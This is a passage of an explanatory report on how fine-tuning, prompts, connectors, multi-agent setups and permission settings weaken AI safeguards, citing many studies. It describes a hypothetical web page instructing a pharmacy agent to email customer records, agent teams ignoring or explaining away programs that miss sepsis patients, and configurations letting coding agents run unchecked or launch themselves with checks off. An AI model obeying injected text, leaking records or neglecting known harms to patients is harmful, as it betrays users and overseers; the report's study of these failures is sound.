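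How new the answers are to the model seems to matter as well. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a model on its own answers to the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets. This did far less damage than training it on the datasets' answers, so fine-tuning itself can't be the whole cause.

### When the new data resembles the safety data

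Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, asked whether fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards more when the new examples resemble the developer's safety-training data. Developers rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own chat models from versions of Llama-2 that had no safety training.

They started with 7,774 harmful prompts and Llama-2-7B-Chat's replies to them. For each fine-tuning dataset, they selected 1,000 or 5,000 of these safety examples, taking either the most similar to the dataset, the least similar, or a random sample. They measured similarity by comparing a model's internal representations of the examples. They safety-trained models on the selected examples, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a set of 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

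After training on 5,000 safety examples, the smaller model gave harmful replies to about 7% of test requests. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised the rate to 44.7% when the safety examples were similar to the fine-tuning data and 39.7% when they were dissimilar. The gap was wider in a larger model fine-tuned on SAMSum, where the rate was 80.3% with similar safety examples and 70.0% with dissimilar ones.

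Dissimilar safety data helped, but it prevented only a small part of the loss. The results also don't always follow the expected order. With 1,000 safety examples, the smaller model did worse after fine-tuning on Alpaca when the examples were random (56.3%) than when they were the most similar ones (48.3%). The amount of safety data may matter more, since using all 7,774 examples lowered the rate to 32.3%.

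A deployer can make little use of this finding because it doesn't know what safety data the developer used. But Hsiung and colleagues suggest that a developer that offers fine-tuning could compare a customer's data with the safety data used to train several models, then offer the model whose refusals are likely to weaken least.

### Models for medicine, law and finance

Most companies don't fine-tune on Alpaca, and in Cao and colleagues' tests the type of data made a large difference. They counted refusals as weakened if the share of harmful requests a model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points. With LoRA, a common low-cost fine-tuning method, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 versions of seven chat models, and Dolly did so in 18. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before training on general instructions or code and between 34% and 59% afterwards. But MedQA,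 a set of medical exam questions, did not weaken refusals in any model by this definition, and school maths problems did so in only one.

Fine-tuning may weaken refusals more in products that talk to patients. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a clinical assistant built by fine-tuning the small model Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. After fine-tuning, the model's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions about making illegal drugs. Its accuracy on medical exam questions fell only slightly, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a company that tested only medical knowledge would probably have missed the problem.

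I suspect that the form of the examples matters more than their subject. Training on consultations teaches the model to help with whatever a person asks, while an exam question has only one correct option. But this can't be the full explanation, because *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on MedQA substantially weakened refusals in Llama-3.1-8B, which kept them in Cao and colleagues' tests.

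Other results for specialised models are milder. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, fine-tuned three very small models for healthcare, law and finance. One refused nothing even before this training. For the other two, the share of harmful requests they didn't refuse rose by an average of 3.3 percentage points. The largest rise was in Google's Gemma-2 2B after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%. Legal training changed the rate by less than two points.

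*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a public medical version of Llama-2, which still refused all 100 plainly harmful requests. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

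Medical safety also involves more than refusing harmful requests. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety over several turns of conversation, gave the general model Qwen3-8B a score of 5.60 and a medical version of it 4.50. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that another medical version of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on all six of its safety measures, which included handling contradictory information and treating demographic groups fairly. These faults are closer to giving a bad medical answer than to failing to refuse a harmful request.

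Customer service is harder to judge from this evidence. The nearest equivalent may be SAMSum, a dataset of chats and their summaries, since a shop might want to summarise its customers' chats. In the 2024 study by Qi and colleagues, fine-tuning on SAMSum raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, but left Gemma's almost unchanged, at 2.0% compared with 1.8%.

### Why the results disagree

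Some of the disagreement is real, because models and training data differ. Much of it seems to come from how researchers train and test.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues, at Canada's National Research Council, fine-tuned four small models and tracked their safety over five passes through the data. Safety generally worsened in the first one or two passes and then improved, for reasons that are unclear. By the end, the two larger models were about as safe as before on average, and only the smallest had become more harmful. The last version was usually the most accurate, so a company would probably choose it. An experiment that stops early could therefore make fine-tuning look more dangerous than it is in practice. Cao and colleagues trained on only 1,600 examples, although they found a large loss of safety in models that companies could plausibly use.

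Different tests can give opposite results. After training on school maths, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. Results also depend on whether researchers count refusals or harmful content, since a model that responds to a dangerous question with a warning and no useful detail has failed to refuse but hasn't given a harmful reply.

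Some apparent losses of refusals are scoring errors. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained models on multiple-choice questions and found that some then answered harmful requests with a single letter. The automatic judge often marked these meaningless replies as unsafe. Paramkusham identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't", and at first found that legal training had raised one model's failure rate to 70.2%. But the model was writing "can’t" with a curly apostrophe, which the search missed, and the corrected rate was 10.2%. *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) avoids such searches because they undercount refusals in fine-tuned models.

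Chance also affects how much fine-tuning weakens refusals. Cao and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run three times with different random settings. Rates of harmful compliance typically differed by 5 percentage points among the repeats, and in one case by 26.

These errors don't account for the general finding. Cao and colleagues still found large losses after general instruction training when they used two AI judges from different families, which agreed on 98.7% of the replies from models trained with LoRA. The evidence is much less clear for narrow professional training. Most of it also comes from models far smaller than the best now available, so it is a poor guide to how much those would lose.

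### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to include some harmful requests, paired with refusals, in the training data. When Qi and colleagues added 250 such examples to the Alpaca dataset in 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful replies after fine-tuning fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. Adding 1,000 examples did no better, at 22.1%, and both rates were still well above the original model's 5.5%.

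Hsiung and colleagues had more success with SAMSum. Adding safety examples equal to 3% of the data cut the rate of harmful replies from 29.7% to 2.7% without making the summaries worse. With Alpaca, the same proportion reduced the rate only from 32.3% to 21.7%, and the model's general quality score fell from 5.96 to 5.66 out of 10.

The larger drawback may be that the model starts refusing harmless requests. A pharmacy's customer who asks which painkillers are dangerous with alcohol needs an answer, even though the question contains the word "dangerous". *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on different numbers of plain refusals. With 256, the model answered 48% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, but with 2,048 it answered only 16%. With up to 1,024 examples that explained the danger without a stock refusal, it answered at least 71% of the harmless requests and still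 complied with few harmful ones.

*Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests reduced unsafe replies in general from 26% to 0.1%, but it also raised wrongful refusals from 2% to 74%, a rate few companies would want in a product they sell.

Safety examples mixed into the fine-tuning data also have to contain refusals. Paramkusham mixed in a well-known "safety" dataset that consisted mostly of helpful answers, and the two models that had refused harmful requests beforehand became less safe, by 9.6 points on average. *AsFT* (2025) reports that mixing in safety data works well only within a narrow range of learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the model.

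### Limiting how far the model moves

Deployers can also limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. In 2024 Qi and colleagues penalized changes to the probabilities of a reply's first five tokens and constrained later tokens much less. SafeLoRA, which Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested, compares a model's parameters before and after safety training to find the changes associated with safety. If the changes from fine-tuning conflict too much with those safety changes, SafeLoRA removes the conflicting part.

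The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with each method. The two studies used different tests and judges, so the rates are comparable only within a row.

| Method | Model and task | Harmful replies, ordinary → limited | Task score, ordinary → limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens protected | Llama-2-7B-Chat, chat summaries | 23.4% → 3.2% | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| First tokens protected | Llama-2-7B-Chat, school maths | 3.3% → 2.0% | 41.7 → 37.4 |
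| SafeLoRA, safest version | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 6.9% → 2.5% | 68.5 → 49.7 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 6.9% → 3.2% | 68.5 → 67.8 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | Qwen-3-4B, school maths | 8.5% → 6.9% | 72.8 → 79.1 |
| SafeLoRA, most accurate version | Qwen-3-8B, science questions | 5.7% → 9.7% | 77.7 → 75.9 |

Protecting the first tokens gave a good trade-off between safety and performance for chat summaries, which is some of the best evidence that those tokens matter. How much accuracy is lost with SafeLoRA depends heavily on which version a company uses. For Llama-3.1-8B, the safest version lowered maths accuracy by almost 19 points, while the most accurate version lowered it by less than a point and kept most of the safety benefit. With Qwen-3-8B on science questions, SafeLoRA made the model both less accurate and less safe.

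*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) treats mixing in safety data and limiting how far the model's weights move as two ways of making the same trade-off between safety and task performance. Developers could ease this trade-off by training models to refuse even partway through a reply. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that start out harmful and then turn into a refusal, and the model lost less of its safety in later harmless fine-tuning. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also found that a different training method could make a model suppress unsafe text much more strongly well after the opening words.

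### Repairing and retesting the model

A company can try to restore a model's refusals after fine-tuning. For the clinical assistant, *SafeTune* reports that one quick adjustment to the parameters raised the refusal rate from 57.5% to 72.0%, while accuracy on the medical exam fell only from 50.6% to 50.0%. A full-strength version of the same adjustment lowered the refusal rate to 13.5% and exam accuracy to 20.7%.

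The company has to retest the model to know whether it needs a repair or whether a repair has worked. Paramkusham recommends retesting after every adaptation. This doesn't make the model less useful, but it takes time, and the company has to test the exact version it plans to release, because two fine-tuning runs on the same data can produce very different models. The tests should include harmless requests that sound harmful, and someone should read a sample of the replies, which in Paramkusham's case would soon have revealed the curly apostrophes.

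Developers that offer fine-tuning on their own servers can require a test before they release the new model to the customer. With open-weight models, Qi and colleagues suggest writing the requirement into the licence, though they acknowledge that enforcing it is difficult. (A later section covers when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties.)

Deployers should also test fine-tuned models that they download. People can remove refusals from open-weight models on purpose, and *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) includes such models in its survey of models shared on public sites. A company that picks one because it codes well may not realise that the refusals are gone, particularly if the model's page has no safety notes.

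## How applications and connectors are built on models

Many deployers never change a model's parameters, but the prompts, connectors and other software they add can still weaken its safeguards. Researchers have studied how people build these additions by interviewing them and examining thousands of public programs.

### How teams write, test and hand over prompts

In 2023, many companies were adding AI assistants to their products, often with engineers who had never worked with a language model. For *Building Your Own Product Copilot*, Parnin, Soares and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 of these engineers, 14 at Microsoft and 12 at other companies.

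The engineers wrote prompts mostly by trial and error, and one warned that changing a single word could spoil the whole product. As the prompts grew, teams split them into templates, rules and examples that software assembled for each request. They kept old versions of these pieces but had no system for tracking how well the prompts worked over time. Someone had to search the logs to see the text the model had received.

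Testing was difficult because a model can answer the same question differently each time. One engineer ran every test ten times and accepted the result if at least seven runs passed. That is a weak standard for a safeguard, though it may be good enough for the layout of an answer. If the pharmacy in the first section tested its instruction to refer prescription questions to a pharmacist this way, the instruction could fail in three of the ten runs and still be accepted. Another engineer tried to automate the tests but had to stop because of the cost.

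Some companies sent every request through a content filter. The filter didn't always catch enough, so engineers added their own rules and lists of banned phrases. Privacy rules limited what the engineers could learn after launch. One knew that customers often used the "explain" feature, but not what they had asked it to explain. Safety reviews were new to most of the engineers, and one review took two weeks, compared with a day or two for a security or privacy review.

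Models have improved greatly since then, but testing was still informal in 2025. Between February and May of that year, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people for *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), all of whom worked on AI products in fields such as health care, law and education. Twelve said they started with "vibe checks", trying out the product and judging its answers by feel. The researchers defend this practice as a sensible response to unpredictable models. It probably works well for tone, but it is less likely to reveal a rare mistake. One participant, who worked on medical software, said a single wrong word could negate an entire clinical report.

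Many teams collected test results but couldn't act on them, because they couldn't tell whether a bad answer came from the prompt, the documents the software had retrieved or the model itself. Van der Maden and colleagues also summarise a study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which only 36.3% reported having proper ways to evaluate their products.

Only six of the 19 people described documenting and sharing how they worked. Suppose a pharmacy employee adds a line about blood pressure tablets to the system prompt after a customer gets a bad answer, and then leaves the company. Her successor sees an odd sentence with no explanation and deletes it to shorten the prompt. If nobody wrote a test for that bad answer, he will have no warning that it may return.

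A shared workspace may help with such handovers. *LLARS* (2026) describes one where programmers write and test prompts together with specialists such as counsellors. The six specialists and three programmers interviewed preferred this to passing documents back and forth. However, the workspace's developers ran the evaluation, which didn't measure whether fewer safety instructions went missing.

### Faults between the model and the code

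An application can fail even when its model and its code each work as specified. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) call this an integration failure. They use the term only for faults that can be reduced by changing how the parts interact, without retraining the model or repairing someone else's software.

Researchers studied 100 open-source applications, as they stood in May 2024, that searched a database for relevant passages and added them to the model's prompt. They read more than 3,000 problem reports, confirmed 320 defects, and then looked for similar ones in all 100 applications. They found 546 defects of 18 kinds, and 77 of the applications had more than three kinds. The table shows some defects that could affect a safeguard.

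| Fault | Applications affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt can outgrow the context window | 85 of 100 | The software sends the entire chat history with each message |
| The software doesn't check the format of its input | 83 of 100 | A PDF reader treats a scanned document as an empty file |
| The software loses track of the conversation | 44 of 100 | An agent runs commands that have already failed |
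| The prompt doesn't rule out unwanted behaviour | 14 of 100 | A role-playing character answers a question about breaking into someone's account |
| The software ignores which user is asking | 10 of the 19 that run system commands | One user can read or damage another's files |

Many of the other defects, such as overly long answers, only made a product slow or annoying. But a mundane defect can matter a great deal in some products. If the pharmacy's software treats a customer's scanned medication list as empty, the model will answer her question about ibuprofen as though she takes no other medication.

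Repairs can also remove information. For prompts that are too long, Shao and colleagues suggest keeping only the recent messages, among other remedies. That would stop the software from failing, but it could also drop the message in which a customer mentioned kidney disease. (The 85% figure is probably out of date, since the researchers were working with limits as low as 4,096 tokens and current models accept far more.)

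These faults are hard to find by reading the code. A programmer could check every line of the pharmacy's software and find nothing wrong. *LIDL* (2026) analysed 146 integration defects and attributed many of them to how code and model interact, including the wording of a prompt or the model's response to it.

Applications also inherit problems from components that other people made. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (Ma, Quan and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,859 applications collected from Hugging Face, a site where people share models and the software built on them. The study found that 49% of the applications used code libraries with known security flaws. In 70% of the affected applications, some of the flawed libraries already had fixed versions.

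The models were harder to trace because only 2,008 of the applications listed which ones they used. Of the 2,975 models listed, 42.8% were fine-tuned versions of other models, and the longest chain of fine-tuning had 40 steps. Since even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals, a company that picks a model late in such a chain can't assume that the original developer's safety tests still apply. However, most of the applications had attracted little attention, and the most popular category was image generation, so these findings may not apply well to large commercial chatbots.

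### What connectors can reach and who can use them

Under the Model Context Protocol, a connector gives the application a list of tools, and the model chooses which to call and when. The protocol doesn't require the application to ask the user first.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, studied how 1,723 applications on GitHub handle this. They read the code of 50 applications themselves and used a model to classify the rest. When they checked 30 of the results, 96.5% of the labels were correct.

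Only 37.2% of the applications had an approval prompt that stopped a tool from running until the user responded, while 77.2% had a setting for switching connectors or tools on and off in advance. A fifth had neither. Logging was available in 90.8%, but a log can only help someone find out afterwards what went wrong. About a fifth of the applications were tools for building or testing AI systems, where a missing approval prompt may matter less.

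#### Permissions

Connectors often offer more tools than a user needs. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) reports that GitHub's official connector has over 90 tools, including some that delete files and harmless ones that read proposed changes. According to the paper, most applications give users no easy way to allow only a safe selection. Majeed and colleagues also counted applications that could only switch off a whole connector, which may explain why their 77.2% figure seems to conflict with this. In those applications, a user who needs one of GitHub's tools has to accept all of them.

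A connector's list of tools can also grow after the user has approved it. If the connector's maker adds a tool for deleting a project, almost all applications make it available to the model automatically. Makers also tend to request new permissions as they add features and keep the old ones, as *MCP-38* (2026) points out.

Agent skills have a similar problem. These are packages of instructions and code that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 of them and confirmed that 6,590, almost 10%, did more than their task required. Some collected unnecessary data and others took unnecessary actions.

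#### Stored credentials

Many connectors don't check who is using them. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 7,973 connectors running on the internet and found that 40.55% let anyone use their tools without a credential. Another 29% relied on a fixed key or token. The remaining 30.45% used OAuth, a standard that lets people log in and grant access to their accounts.

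A fixed key is easy to set up, but it works for anyone who copies it until its owner cancels it. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) found connectors whose makers had left working keys in the published code, including one for Excel that contained a key to Google's Gemini. (A stored credential also played a part in the PocketOS incident, which a later section covers.)

#### Maintenance

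*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) analysed 8,401 projects from six marketplaces and classified more than half as low-value or abandoned, and abandoned connectors may never get security fixes.

Connectors in the official registry, by contrast, change often. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) covers all 21,643 connectors listed there in August 2026. Half of those with public code had received an update within about 16 days. Of the 8,900 connectors with more than one version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination without changing their identifying names, and 370 had moved to a different internet host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine. But the protocol doesn't notify people who have already installed the connector, so they can't tell a routine move from a takeover.

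The registry also doesn't record what each connector's tools do, so it can't show when a tool's behaviour changes. A connector that a deployer reviewed in January may behave quite differently by March.

### Do these faults harm anyone?

Kraishan used a program to search the code of 14,353 connectors for patterns that suggest a weakness, and it flagged 11.1% for a serious one. He checked a sample of the program's findings by hand and found that 56% were correct. For one serious fault, in which outside text could run as a command, 7 of 42 findings were correct. After adjusting for these errors, he estimated that about 7.6% of the connectors had a serious weakness. One much-discussed attack puts malicious instructions in a connector's tool descriptions. The program found no obvious cases of this, though it could have missed disguised ones.

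A scan may correctly identify a weakness that no one can exploit, or one in a connector that no one uses. The typical connector in the registry had one star on GitHub, which suggests very few users. A scan counts a weakness in such a connector the same as one in a widely used product.

Figures on missing credentials, including the 40.55%, do not measure how many people are at risk. A connector that offers public weather forecasts may not need a log-in, while a single open connector to a hospital's records would expose many patients.

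Public code leaves out most commercial products, as Shao and colleagues acknowledge. It also can't show how people respond to a safeguard, such as whether they read an approval prompt or just click through it.

User reports are closer to actual harm, but few are clear. Ma and colleagues found 459 possible reports of risks in applications, but after reading them judged that only 50 were in fact reports of risks. In one, someone who had just opened a HuggingChat account found four conversations that seemed to belong to other people, although they may have been leftover test data. Researchers would need incident records and usage figures to know how often such things happen, and the companies hold most of these.

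### Three acceptable tools that are unsafe together

Checking each tool separately can miss a danger that comes from combining them. Suppose a pharmacy gives its staff an AI agent with three tools. One reads customers' records, which staff need for their work. Another reads web pages so the agent can check whether a supplier has a drug in stock. The third sends email. A different manager approves each tool, and each decision is reasonable.

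A pharmacy employee asks the agent to find out whether a supplier has Mrs Clark's tablets and to email the supplier if it doesn't. The agent opens her record to check the dose, reads the supplier's page and writes the email. To be helpful, it adds all the information it has about the order, including her diagnosis. Her private information has now left the pharmacy, even though nobody attacked it.

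Someone could deliberately cause a leak by putting text on a web page that asks any AI agent reading it to send customer details to a certain address. OpenAI's Model Spec gives such text no authority, but a model that obeys it anyway already has the records and can send them.

Removing the record reader would leave the agent with little data worth stealing. Removing email would take away the obvious way to send data out. Without the web tool, a stranger would have a harder time getting instructions to the agent, but the agent could still include too much information in an email by accident.

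*MCP-38* notes that any agent with several tools has all their permissions at once. Someone therefore has to review the whole set, and do so again whenever a tool is added or changed. The pharmacy could let the agent email only its own staff, or require approval for any outside message written after the agent has opened a record. These limits are in the harness, so they would work even if the model made a mistake, but they would also slow down some legitimate messages.

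### Why a team of agents can be less safe than one

Deployers also combine agents, giving each one part of a large job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether a team of agents would behave as safely as a single agent running on the same model. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models. In the software tasks, each team had one agent as project manager and eight as programmers.

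In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. The researchers tested each program on 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Meeting the 95% target meant catching at least 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half the cases. The agents therefore had to choose between the safety target and the budget.

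Teams of agents tended to sacrifice more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, a team's program caught about 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The second task is evidence against the idea that better models make worse teams, which the first task might suggest. In the second task, the agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other four models. A deployer can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

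#### Who checks the whole program?

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why people in a group may fail to help in an emergency. An agent assigned one part of the program often didn't test the finished version on patient data. If it noticed that the program would miss sick patients, it was more likely than an agent working alone to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Staying within an assigned task is usually good behaviour, but in these teams it could leave no agent responsible for the patients.

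The researchers had a model read the agents' logs and record whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams' programs. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence for the researchers' explanation of the sepsis results. In the news task, Opus 4.7 was the only model for which the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap.

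#### Which remedies worked

Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped somewhat with two models in the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the gap in that task either.

Teams did better when one programmer was the "safety lead", who had to make sure that the finished program met the safety goal and could change any file to fix a problem. They did best when the project manager also wrote a document setting out the safety requirements before dividing up the work. With both measures, teams did about as well as single agents on the sepsis task for all five models. On the news task, teams came within a few points of single agents, except for Opus 4.6 teams, which remained 8 points behind.

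The document made agents' decisions more cautious but didn't make them test the program more often, so it seems to have helped in a different way from the safety lead.

The researchers also had agents write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Opus 4.1, teams wrote less ethical proposals than a single agent did, but teams with an independent ethics lead wrote more ethical ones. For most of the other models, the difference between a single agent and a team without an ethics lead was smaller.

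All the models came from one developer, and the researchers deliberately set goals that no program could meet at the same time. Teams with achievable goals might behave better. Still, a safety lead is easy for a deployer to try, and the result suggests that "everyone is responsible" is a poor instruction for agents.

### Licence terms and safety information that go missing

A developer that releases an open-weight model can set conditions in its licence. The licence for Google's Gemma models, for example, forbids some uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include a copy of the terms. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that when people published a modified Gemma model under a different licence, they most often chose Apache-2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains these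 restrictions.

More licence conditions are lost when someone builds an application on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) compared the licences of models with those of the software that used them. Only 0.4% of the software projects kept the obligations of licences written specifically for machine learning. Permissive licences, which have few conditions, were kept in 91.9% of cases.

Sometimes the original terms were never clear. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) traced 232,270 chains of datasets, models and applications. In 91,067 of them (39%), an item with an unknown licence was followed by one with a definite licence. A company that sees "MIT" on a model's page has little reason to suspect that an earlier version came with conditions.

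Changing the label probably doesn't cancel the original conditions, but a deployer can't follow conditions it has never seen. The same problem affects Qi and colleagues' proposal, discussed in the previous section, to use the licence to require safety tests after fine-tuning. If the licence is lost the first time the model is modified, it won't inform later deployers of the requirement.

Information about safety tests can be just as hard to find. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, looked for eight kinds of public safety information, such as protections and test results, for each of 30 widely used agents available by the end of 2025. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. For 25 of the agents, the maker had published no results from its own safety tests. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than just the model underneath.

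A company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing, so these gaps don't prove that companies skipped the tests. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments.

The gaps were largest for business products, many of which let customers build their own agents. These platforms often leave customers to set up optional protections themselves. HubSpot's agent builder, for example, requires approval for actions by default, but agents that start automatically can run without approval. HubSpot also had an outside firm test the product's security, but published neither the methods nor the results.

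## Programmers who stop reading approval prompts

A coding agent can edit files, install software and run commands on a programmer's computer. Its harness often asks the programmer to approve an action before running it, but this only helps if the programmer reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. In an experiment Anthropic funded, testers also approved most of the dangerous requests.

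### When the agent asks

Suppose a programmer at the pharmacy asks Claude Code to find out why the app sometimes fails to apply a discount. The agent can read the code without asking. Before the agent runs the app's tests or edits a file, the harness shows her the proposed action and waits. She can refuse, approve the action once or, as Anthropic explains, allow it from then on. If she is at lunch when a request appears, the agent will still be waiting when she gets back.

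This is Manual mode. Anthropic also offers modes that ask less often.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files and run a built-in set of read-only commands |
| Accept edits | Also change files in the working folder, and move or delete them there |
| Plan | Explore the code and propose a plan, but usually not edit anything until the user approves the plan |
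| Auto | Take most actions, with a second model reviewing the riskier ones |
| Bypass permissions | Almost anything |

The programmer can also write allow rules in a settings file, giving standing permission for particular kinds of command. Choosing "don't ask again" at a prompt has a similar effect and takes one click.

Anthropic built all of these shortcuts, so using one isn't necessarily a workaround. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises against skipping the checks outside isolated environments, and a programmer who bypasses them on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it is following that advice. It becomes a workaround if she does the same because she is tired of clicking, on a computer that can reach the pharmacy's customer records.

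### How Claude Code's users respond

| What Anthropic measured | Result | Still unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% | How many of the actions were harmless |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% | How many rejections had to do with safety |
| Active command-line users who had written an allow rule for shell commands, June 2026 | 49.5% | How often they relied on it |
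| Users who had bypassed the checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% | Whether they did so once or every day |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% | How many people started them |

The share of users with an allow rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. The approval rate may also have risen, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported it as 93%.

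Someone could approve 97% of requests and still read every one, because most commands are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, the reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%, but in a separate test it rejected 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by deleting something permanently.

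The rejected plans are better evidence that people treat the two kinds of request differently. Many of those rejections probably weren't about danger, since users also reject a plan when they want Claude Code to change it. But people have to read plans to find so much to change. A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the programmer's own project in ordinary language. It also comes once, while prompts about commands may come every few minutes.

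### Why allowing Python can allow almost anything

Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command and that another 43% have rules for interpreters, such as Python, that allow nearly as much. These seem to be shares of all active command-line users. If so, almost everyone who had written an allow rule had written a very broad one. If they are shares of only the people with rules, about 24% of all users have such a broad rule.

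Suppose the agent working on the pharmacy's app wants to run a short Python script that adds up some prices. The programmer has already approved several scripts like it, so she allows every command that begins with "python". Python is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so a script can do nearly everything she can do from her own account. The agent writes these scripts itself, and the harness now runs them without prompting her. The next script might add up more prices, or it might delete a folder or send the customer list to another computer.

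A narrow rule is much safer. If she allows only a code formatter, which tidies the layout of code, to run without asking, she avoids a lot of pointless prompts and will still be asked about most other commands.

The security company UpGuard examined more than 18,000 configuration files that programmers had published on GitHub. Its *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026) reports that a fifth of the developers had let agents take high-risk actions without oversight. People don't usually publish these files, so the share may not hold for programmers in general. Users don't always come up with the broad rules themselves. UpGuard notes that Claude Code may propose permission to run any Python script.

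Codex has made similar offers. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows a session in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt included an option not to ask again about the editing command, and that option was not limited to the file being edited.

Trębacz and colleagues found that even inside OpenAI, a "sizable minority" of Codex users had such a rule, allowing all commands beginning with "python". One configuration file, which the researchers called their "favorite discovery", always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks off.

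### One dangerous command per session

For its experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the research company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

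Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's reviewer on the same commands. (The 137 and the 110 in the table follow from the other figures by subtraction.)

| | Automated reviewer blocked it | Automated reviewer allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the reviewer caught 89%. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point to what the reviewer caught alone.

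The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat.

People usually call this approval fatigue, and it resembles what happened to nurses who kept having to override the morphine alarm. But fatigue within the session can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands before they had seen many prompts. They may have brought the habit from earlier work or found the commands hard to understand. Fatigue may not explain all of the later drop either. People who approve everything quickly probably get through more prompts, so they may have made up more of the group that reached 50 prompts.

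### Limits of the experiment

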